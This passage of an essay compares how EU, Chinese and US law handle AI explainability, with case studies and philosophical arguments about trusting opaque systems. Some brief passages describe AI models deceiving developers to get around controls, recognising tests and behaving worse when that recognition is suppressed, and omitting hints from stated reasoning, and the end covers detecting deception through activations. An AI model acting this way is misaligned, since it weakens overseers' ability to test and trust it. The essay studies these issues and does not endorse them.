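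Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body, could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect. A bank that builds a loan system on a general-purpose model now has some legal support when it asks the developer for documentation. It has less if the developer released the model openly, because Article 53 then waives the duty to provide documentation to authorities and business customers. The waiver does not cover models powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, and developers who qualify for it must still publish a summary of the training content.

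Tran (2026) argues in *Brokerage in the Black Box* that the Act's transparency requirements risk becoming largely symbolic, because its confidentiality article limits requests to what is "strictly necessary" without defining the term, and companies need little evidence to claim a trade secret. The judgment in CK's case should make such claims harder to sustain against a person who asks about her own data, but it gives no similar help to a researcher who wants to know how a model was trained.

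### China's filings and testing quotas

In China, companies give most of the information to the state. Since March 2022, those whose recommendation algorithms could sway public opinion have had to file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, within ten working days of launching a service. The filing must include the algorithm's type, its field of use and a risk assessment. The regulator publishes a short description of each algorithm's principles and purpose, but not the risk assessment.

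The rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, extended filing requirements and security assessments to public chatbots. If officials inspect a company, it must explain where its training data came from, how people labelled the data and how the algorithm works. On the last point, an honest developer could describe the training procedure and the network's design, but could not explain how the trained network produces a particular answer.

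Chinese regulators put more weight on tests. Under a technical standard from February 2024, a company must write at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, from incitement against the state to discrimination and unreliable answers, and test its model on at least 1,000 of them. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample that it should answer. The second limit prevents a model from doing well by refusing everything. A national standard that follows the same approach took effect in November 2025.

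The quotas are a crude response to uncertainty about what a model will produce, and they don't make the model any easier to explain. A model can give 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions and still pass. The company also writes the questions, so the result depends on how well it foresees what users will ask.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework gives poor explainability a prominent place. A national standards committee published it in September 2024 as part of China's work to carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative. The risks it lists include that nobody can fully see how deep learning reaches its outputs, which makes them hard to predict, correct or trace when something goes wrong. Wu made nearly the same complaint at Bletchley Park. The proposed remedy is to keep improving explainability until developers can clearly explain a system's internal structure, reasoning and results.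 The newsletter AI Safety in China describes this as a call for more research. The framework is guidance and sets no test of what counts as an explanation, so a developer can't fail to comply with it. Version 2.0, published in September 2025, kept poor explainability among the risks that come from the technology itself.

China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 gives a refused borrower a stronger legal position. If an automated decision has a major effect on her rights, she can ask the company to explain it and can reject a decision made by automated means alone. The law doesn't specify what the explanation must contain, and no ruling comparable to the one in CK's case seems to have settled the question.

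Wu complained of a lack of transparency, but the Chinese government gives the public much less information than it collects. Open release, which he proposed at Bletchley Park, would make model weights public but leave the risk assessments in the regulator's files. In Europe, much of the documentation under Article 53 also goes only to officials, and they have to request it, whereas Chinese officials receive some information by default.

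China may introduce stricter rules. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping called for new AI laws, technical monitoring of risks and emergency response systems. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing for DigiChina, expects more testing of abilities before release and tighter limits on what companies may release, though Xi also repeated China's commitment to open source. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies noticed that he spoke of "loss of control" over AI, apparently for the first time. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group described the current requirements on foundation models as modest. None of these analysts reported a plan to make companies explain individual outputs.

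### Reasons for a refusal in the United States

The United States has no general law on AI, but its credit law has required lenders to give reasons for refusals since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing regulation, a lender normally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. An applicant who is refused is entitled to the specific, principal reasons, and a lender can't just write that she failed to reach the required score.

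The official commentary on the regulation suggests how a lender that uses a scoring system can find the reasons for rejecting an applicant. The lender compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed, and reports the factors on which she fell furthest below that average.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall |
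|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Time in current job | 14 | 15 | 1 |
| Income | 28 | 26 | None |
| Total | 52 | 61 | 9 |

Debt is clearly the principal reason. The bank doesn't have to tell her why debt takes so many points off her score, but it must name the factors that really counted, even if she would be puzzled by how they relate to repayment.

A neural network has no such column of points. The bank would have to create one with a method such as SHAP, which suits the American rule better than the European ruling. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that SHAP may not reveal whether more income would help an applicant, but the American notice doesn't have to include that. A counterfactual would show it, and the judges in CK's case seemed to prefer that sort of information. Krishna and colleagues found that explanation methods often rank the same inputs differently. This is a problem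 for the American rule, because two lenders with identical models could, in good faith, send the same person different "principal reasons".

In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for the regulation, told lenders that having an algorithm too complicated to understand was no excuse for failing to give a reason. Amodei therefore had a good legal basis for citing mortgages as a task for which the law rules out some models, though it doesn't rule out black boxes as such. A lender that feeds twenty numbers into a neural network can change them and see which ones affect the decision. A lender that has a language model judge letters and bank statements will find it much harder to say truthfully which four things decided the case.

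### American laws on frontier models

Newer American laws address disasters rather than individual decisions such as loan refusals. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heaviest duties apply to those with revenue above $500 million a year. These large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. With each new model, they must also publish a report, which can be a system card, covering the model's intended uses, their assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators.

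SB 53 improves on voluntary system cards by requiring developers to keep publishing and by prohibiting materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Developers must also report serious incidents to a state office, usually within 15 days. These include some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. Developers must report what happened, but they need not know why the model did it. They can also redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish.

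New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and later amended to resemble California's law, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours and creates an office to oversee them. Reports filed this quickly may well contain less explanation, since investigators will have had less time to examine the model.

Federal officials have so far relied on older powers. The Federal Trade Commission confirmed in October 2026 that it had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. A subpoena can make a company hand over records that no system card contains, but not an explanation that nobody there has worked out. Internal emails might still show how much the staff thought they understood.

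Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals before Congress, the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts. Each would set up a federal regulator and evaluations, and would let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies, where they could presumably learn far more than from a published report. Evaluators can justify blocking a model if they see it do something dangerous, so the bills could work without any advance in interpretability. None had become law by 4 December 2026.

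### Could anyone supply an account of the computation?

None of these laws requires a developer to show how a model's internal computation led to a particular answer. The goals set out in the Chinese framework come closest, but the framework isn't binding. The ruling in CK's case even implies that a complete account would be the wrong thing to send a customer, since the judges rejected a detailed description of every step.

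If a legislature demanded such an account for language models, nobody could comply reliably. Attribution graphs usually fall short even on brief prompts, and natural language autoencoders can make up details. If a bank's refusal letter included a made-up missed payment, the bank would be giving the applicant a false reason. The American rule requires the bank to report the factors that really counted, and the European ruling requires it to report the procedure it actually applied. An impressive but unfaithful explanation could therefore leave the bank worse off than a plain counterfactual.

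Lawmakers have therefore mostly asked for information that people can provide, and this reveals a good deal about a model that scores a form. It is harder to ensure that the stated reasons are true, because an applicant sees only one letter about one decision. The Vienna court doubted Dun & Bradstreet's explanation because it described a good score, which was inconsistent with the refusal, but a false explanation that fit the refusal would not have raised that suspicion.

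A regulator or court could check a counterfactual by running the altered application through the same model, if the lender still has it. More than five years passed between the Austrian ruling in CK's favour and the judgment in Luxembourg, and a lender might replace its model many times in that period. When the AI Act's record-keeping rules take effect, they will generally require businesses to keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months. The logs could show the system's inputs and outputs, but someone would also have to preserve the model itself, with its settings and any hidden instructions, to test whether different data would have changed the result.

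## Whether unexplained systems may be trusted

Credit law requires only modest explanations, but even these may be more than people usually expect. People rely every day on drugs, experts and their own hunches without knowing how these work. If a mortgage model predicted defaults better than any loan officer, a bank might reasonably object to giving it up just because nobody can follow its calculations.

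### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and after more than half a century of using lithium, they still aren't sure why it steadies moods. Clinical trials can justify such treatments without an explanation. In a randomised trial, researchers assign the drug to patients at random, so the treated and untreated groups should be alike in every other way. If the treated patients do much better, the drug almost certainly helped them, whatever the mechanism.

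Clear and convincing explanations have sometimes misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred to treat breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, because theory suggested that this would make the cancer less likely to return. Trials eventually showed that the theory was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, which researchers expected to protect them. They developed lung cancer and died at higher rates than the people who didn't take the supplements.

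On this argument, regulators should approve an AI system for specific uses after testing it against the best alternative, and keep checking it afterwards. Insisting on a readable model would be a mistake if that model missed more cancers. The argument is strong where a readable model would be less accurate, though Rudin has shown that such models are often nearly as accurate on data like that in a mortgage form. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the debate, finds a compelling case against medical black boxes that act on their own, but not against every unexplained medical system.

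### People who cannot explain themselves

In 2018 a committee of Britain's House of Lords called it unacceptable to deploy an AI system that could substantially affect someone's life unless the system can give a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2018) argues that this is a double standard, because few human decision-makers could give such an explanation. The paper quotes a researcher who thinks that a human credit checker is more likely to give a loan to a well-groomed young applicant than to an unshaven one, though the checker would probably say the decision was based on income.

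Psychologists have good evidence that people get their own reasons wrong. In a 1977 study, Nisbett and Wilson laid out four identical pairs of stockings in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked directly, almost everyone denied that it had mattered.

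In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon". When the researchers later asked for the name of a detergent, the students were more likely to say "Tide". Across eight such cues, memorising the pairs doubled the share of target answers from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could remember the word pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason, instead saying things like "My mother uses Tide". Language models have similarly followed a hint to an answer and left the hint out of their written reasoning.

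Nisbett and Wilson admit that the shoppers may have denied the effect to avoid looking silly, and they don't claim that people can never report their reasons accurately. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the stocking study doesn't show introspection to be untrustworthy, because it tested whether people knew what had caused their decision, not whether they knew the process of deciding. A refused applicant would still care about the cause. If a loan officer turned her down because her file was at the bottom of the pile, a faithful description of his deliberations wouldn't help her much.

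Zerilli and colleagues support a right to explanations of AI decisions, but want the kind that people give each other. If Mary stays at home on a Saturday, we explain it by saying that she is saving for a house, without describing the state of her neurons. An applicant likewise needs to know which considerations decided her case, and details of the network's layers would only distract from them. Zerilli and colleagues also think that machines have an advantage over people with entrenched prejudices, because developers can often correct bias in a machine by correcting its data.

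Young (2022) describes research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues suggesting that people demand more of algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide. This seems to support the charge of a double standard, though such a standard may still be justified. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts that people are opaque but replies that their opacity is familiar and fairly uniform. Human brains evolved slowly and in similar conditions, and people have long experience of how they go wrong. AI systems change quickly, learn from very different data and may fail in ways that no person would. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend a higher standard for algorithms in some situations.

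Hill probably overstates how alike people are, since loan officers can have very different prejudices. But one officer's prejudices affect only the applications she handles, while a fault in a widely used model can affect every applicant in the country.

### Trust in a reliable process

A more general defence of unexplained systems comes from the theory of knowledge. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, argue that scientists may believe the results of a computer simulation they cannot follow step by step, as long as a reliable process produced them. They call this computational reliabilism and adapt it from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who used the example of an espresso machine. If a reliable machine made today's good cup, tomorrow's cup is more likely to be good than if a bad machine had made today's by luck:

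$$P(\text{next is good} \mid \text{reliable machine}) > P(\text{next is good} \mid \text{bad machine, lucky once})$$

Nobody has to know how the machine works, but somebody needs grounds for calling it reliable. Durán and Formanek describe four:

1. Checks that the program solves its equations correctly and that the results match measurements.
2. Agreement between models built in different ways. One team compared a simulation of an epidemic in Italy that followed individual people with another that divided the population by area. A prediction that both make is less likely to come from a quirk of either.
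3. A record of past successes and failures.
4. The judgement of experts, which they consider fairly weak by itself.

The grounds for trusting a system must also be reliable. A simulation that depends on random numbers is unreliable if its number generator's output isn't random, however carefully researchers have checked the rest.

These grounds suit simulations better than trained networks. Scientists write the equations for an epidemic model, so they can check that the program follows them. Engineers can check a network's training code the same way, but they have no such equations for the trained network. Most of the reasons to trust it therefore have to come from tests and past performance.

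Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning and argues that good test results alone don't make a system reliable. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on about 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from other people by their faces. It scored 0.954 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5. When they shuffled the labels and retrained it, accuracy fell to 48%, so the network had evidently found some real difference between the two sets of pictures. Durán still considers it unreliable, because facial traits don't justify anyone in believing that a person is a criminal. In his version of the theory, reliability also depends on sound scientific practice and on the judgement of the communities that use a system.

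Durán thinks transparency would help little here, because it would show how the network sorted the faces but not whether anyone should believe the result. But he concedes in a footnote that an explanation might reveal that the network ignored everything relevant to crime. A critic can reject the whole idea of criminal faces without looking inside the network. The concession matters more in medicine or lending, where the inputs are usually plausible and a bad pattern is much harder to spot from outside.

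### The patients with asthma

The best-known example of such a pattern comes from a 1990s project that used machine learning to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. The researchers wanted to treat low-risk patients at home. Their neural network made the most accurate predictions, but they also trained a system that produced readable rules. One rule was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of death.

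The rule correctly described the hospital records. Caruana (2017) explains in *Transparent ML* that doctors considered asthmatics with pneumonia very high risk, so they treated them aggressively and often admitted them to intensive care. Asthmatics also tended to seek help sooner. The care worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Suppose that 10% of other patients die, and that asthmatics die 5% of the time with intensive care and 20% of the time without it. A model trained on the records will correctly predict 5% for asthmatics. If a hospital sends home everyone whose predicted risk is below 6%, the asthmatics lose the care that kept their risk low, and 20% of them die.

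Testing the model on more records from the same hospitals would not have revealed the problem, because asthmatics in those records had received intensive care too. A trial of the model in real admissions might have revealed it, but only after patients had been harmed. Caruana adds that collecting the right data would be unethical, because doctors would have to withhold care from asthmatics.

The researchers never showed directly that the neural network had learned the same pattern, though Caruana says it probably had. The team didn't use the network on patients, a decision that *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* calls fortunate, even though the network was accurate on test data. The team could perhaps have removed the asthma problem from the network, but they would still have worried about other bad patterns that the rules had missed. Caruana (2022)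 says in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that there were such patterns, since a later readable model also linked a history of chest pain or heart disease to lower risk.

Defenders of black boxes can reply that nothing was wrong with the model, which predicted deaths under normal treatment, and that the mistake was to use it to decide who needed treatment. Caruana partly agrees. He says the later model is right for health insurers but needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatments. A careful reviewer might have noticed the problem without seeing any rules, but would have had to think of asthma first. Anyone with medical training who read the rule would have seen that something was wrong.

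Similar errors can occur without any change in how patients are treated. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, mentions networks that classify scans as showing cancer based on non-medical information in the image. He suggests that scientists have control over a system to the extent that its results meet the standards of their field and someone can trace how it reached them. A long series of good results can be evidence that a system meets those standards, but the evidence is weaker if nobody can trace how it reached the results.

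### Why a drug trial is a poor comparison for some models

Doctors can learn a lot from trials about how a drug will work, because its chemistry is the same inside and outside the trial. Some language models, however, can recognise tests and may behave differently in them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved worse when researchers suppressed that recognition. More tests of the same kind wouldn't solve this problem, because the model could recognise those too.

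Hill argues that an AI system's ability to give plausible reasons could make matters worse if the reasons hide a dangerous process. People may also give false reasons, but their power is limited and their motives are mostly familiar. This reply to Zerilli and colleagues works only if AI systems might have goals that conflict with people's, which Hill leaves open. It hardly applies to a mortgage model that receives twenty numbers and returns a score, because such a model cannot tell a test from a real application. The comparison with aspirin is much less reassuring for a model that works alone for hours and reads about its own testing.

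Drugs also stay in use longer than AI models. Doctors could gather evidence about aspirin over decades, but a developer may replace a model within months, and the old model's record is only partial evidence about the new one.

### Reasons that people are owed

A reliable system may still treat someone unfairly by giving her no reasons. Vredenburgh (2021), in *The Right to Explanation*, bases a moral right to reasons on an interest she calls informed self-advocacy. People need to be able to put their case to those who decide about them, and to adapt their behaviour to the rules. This matters most in institutions that have power over people and that they can't easily avoid. Someone who needs a home, for example, may have little choice but to deal with banks.

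Vredenburgh thinks people are owed both causal and normative explanations. For the mortgage applicant, a causal explanation would show which rule the bank applied and how her debts led to the refusal, so that she could correct a mistake in her file or pay off a loan. A normative explanation would give the bank's justification for the rule. She could then argue that the rule is unfair, for example because it counts a debt that her former husband ran up in her name. Neither explanation requires an account of every weight in the model, and Vredenburgh argues that the burden of providing them is tolerable.

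Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, doubts that anyone can extract from automated systems what a right to explanation demands, and recommends judging the systems by their outcomes. That approach suits the search for discrimination, but good overall outcomes don't help a person whose file contains a typing error. If a model is right 95% of the time, one applicant in twenty gets the wrong decision, and that applicant can't prove it was wrong without knowing something about what went into the decision.

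The two positions are easier to reconcile when the bank chooses its rules and uses a model only to apply them, because the bank's staff can then justify the rules. When a model has learned patterns from past loans, the bank may be able to show that a certain postcode predicts default but not explain why it should count against this applicant. Vredenburgh's argument gives the bank a reason not to use that pattern, even if it makes the predictions slightly better.

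### Whether explanations improve decisions

Explanations often don't help loan officers and doctors notice when a system is wrong, although this is another benefit expected of them. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a simple model. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and participants saw either how it weighed them or only its prediction.

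People who saw the workings of the two-fact model were better at guessing its predictions, but they didn't follow its advice more closely when it was good. People who saw a model's workings were also worse at noticing its big mistakes, such as one about an apartment with more bathrooms than bedrooms. The researchers suspected that the extra information had distracted people from the apartment itself.

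In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues tested whether people and AI could do better together than either could alone. Participants judged whether reviews were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test, with advice from an AI system about as accurate as they were. The advice helped, but adding explanations did not help further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the system's answer whether it was right or wrong.

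A little arithmetic shows how agreement can rise without any gain in accuracy. Suppose there are two possible answers and the system is right with probability $a$. If people accept right advice with probability $r$ and wrong advice with probability $w$, their own accuracy is

$$ar + (1-a)(1-w)$$

| | Accept right advice | Accept wrong advice | Agree with the system | Get the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
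| Without explanations | 80% | 50% | 74% | 74% |
| With explanations | 85% | 70% | 82% | 74% |

These invented figures assume a system that is right 80% of the time. The explanations lead people to accept more good advice, but also much more bad advice, which cancels the benefit. A company that measured only how much its staff trusted the system would count this as a success.

Both experiments used short tasks and systems much simpler than current language models, so the effects may differ in size today. The danger could well be greater, since a chatbot can write a fluent argument for either answer. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) cites research on a possible remedy, making people think before they accept the advice. A bank could, for example, have its officers record their own decision before they see the model's.

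Wood and Rebera rely mostly on the user's judgement. They argue that well-trained people can use opaque systems responsibly if they know enough about what the systems do. But they also describe judgement as a finite resource. An officer who has to read a page of explanation for every application, for example, may have less attention left for the one that looks odd. Wood and Rebera also warn that putting a person in charge doesn't guarantee that she can step in, because some systems act too fast and some people defer to the machine.

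People also need grounds for trusting the explanations. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) points out that explanations solve nothing unless people trust both them and the system. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) proposes criteria for robust explanations and finds that failing to meet them damages trustworthiness. However, nobody has yet measured how strongly meeting the criteria correlates with correct results. A better test may be whether people who use the explanations make better decisions. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) treats the success of a person and an AI system working together as one of several signs that the combined process is reliable.

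### Which facts an overseer needs

People have to decide whether to trust the organization that uses an AI system, as well as the system itself. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) applies an idea from economics, in which a principal, such as a house owner, depends on an agent, such as a builder, who knows more about the work and has different interests. Here the principal is the public, and the agent is the bank or government agency that makes the decisions. An opaque model can help the agent hide poor work.

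Suppose a bank tests two models on 1,000 people, of whom 100 would default. Each default costs the bank £10,000, and each good borrower it turns away costs it £1,000 in lost profit.

| | Defaulters approved | Good borrowers refused | Total errors | Cost to the bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 | 180 | 200 | £380,000 |
| Model B | 50 | 50 | 100 | £550,000 |

The bank will prefer model A, even though it makes twice as many mistakes, because refused borrowers bear most of the harm. Nobody has to look inside either model to see this. Cofone and Strandburg therefore want companies to disclose how their errors divide between the two types and between social groups. Such figures don't reveal trade secrets or help applicants cheat. A lopsided pattern would create a presumption in favour of further disclosure, and the company would have to justify its choices. An overseer could then ask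 what the developers trained the system to achieve, what data they used and which design they chose.

Cofone and Strandburg are sceptical of the usual excuses for secrecy. Companies warn that applicants will game a system if they know how it works, but gaming is a serious risk only if applicants can easily raise their scores without becoming more suitable. An applicant who pays off her debts, for example, has become a safer borrower. Complexity can also be an excuse, since companies choose which model to use and may pick an unreadable one when a readable one would do nearly as well.

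The proposal is hard to apply in lending. A bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it can't count the good borrowers it turned away. It could lend to a small random sample of those it would normally refuse, which costs money, or rely on estimates. The proposal is even harder to apply to a general chatbot, because an overseer would first have to decide what counts as an error across millions of different requests.

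### The right explanation for each purpose

People need different things from explanations of AI systems, though those who argue about explainability often overlook this. The pneumonia researchers needed to find a bad pattern in their model, while a borrower who is refused a loan needs reasons she can dispute.

| Purpose | What the person needs | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting an error | The cause of the fault, in enough detail to predict which change will fix it | Make the change and test similar cases |
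| Contesting a decision | The data used, the factors that counted, a change that would have altered the result, and the reason for the rule | Rerun the application with corrected data |
| Certifying a product | Results for the intended use, errors by type and group, and the limits of the tests | Independent tests, a comparison with the best alternative, and monitoring after release |
| Detecting deception | Evidence that doesn't depend on what the model says about itself | Try the method on models known to deceive and on honest ones |

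The comparison with medicine works best for certification. A regulator can approve a system without knowing how it works, if the tests cover the way people will use it. The asthma case suggests also checking what patterns the system has learned wherever its decisions will change the conditions that produced its data. An applicant contesting a decision needs to know less about the model but more about their own case, and a certificate that the system is usually right would not help them.

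An auditor looking for deception needs almost the opposite of what a customer needs from a letter. She can do without a clear and complete explanation, and a persuasive one from the model itself would be worth very little. A single reliable signal in the activations could be enough to stop a model from acting, even if nobody could explain the rest of the computation. But she must know how often the signal appears in honest models, or she will repeat the mistake of the blue team that accused all three honest models.
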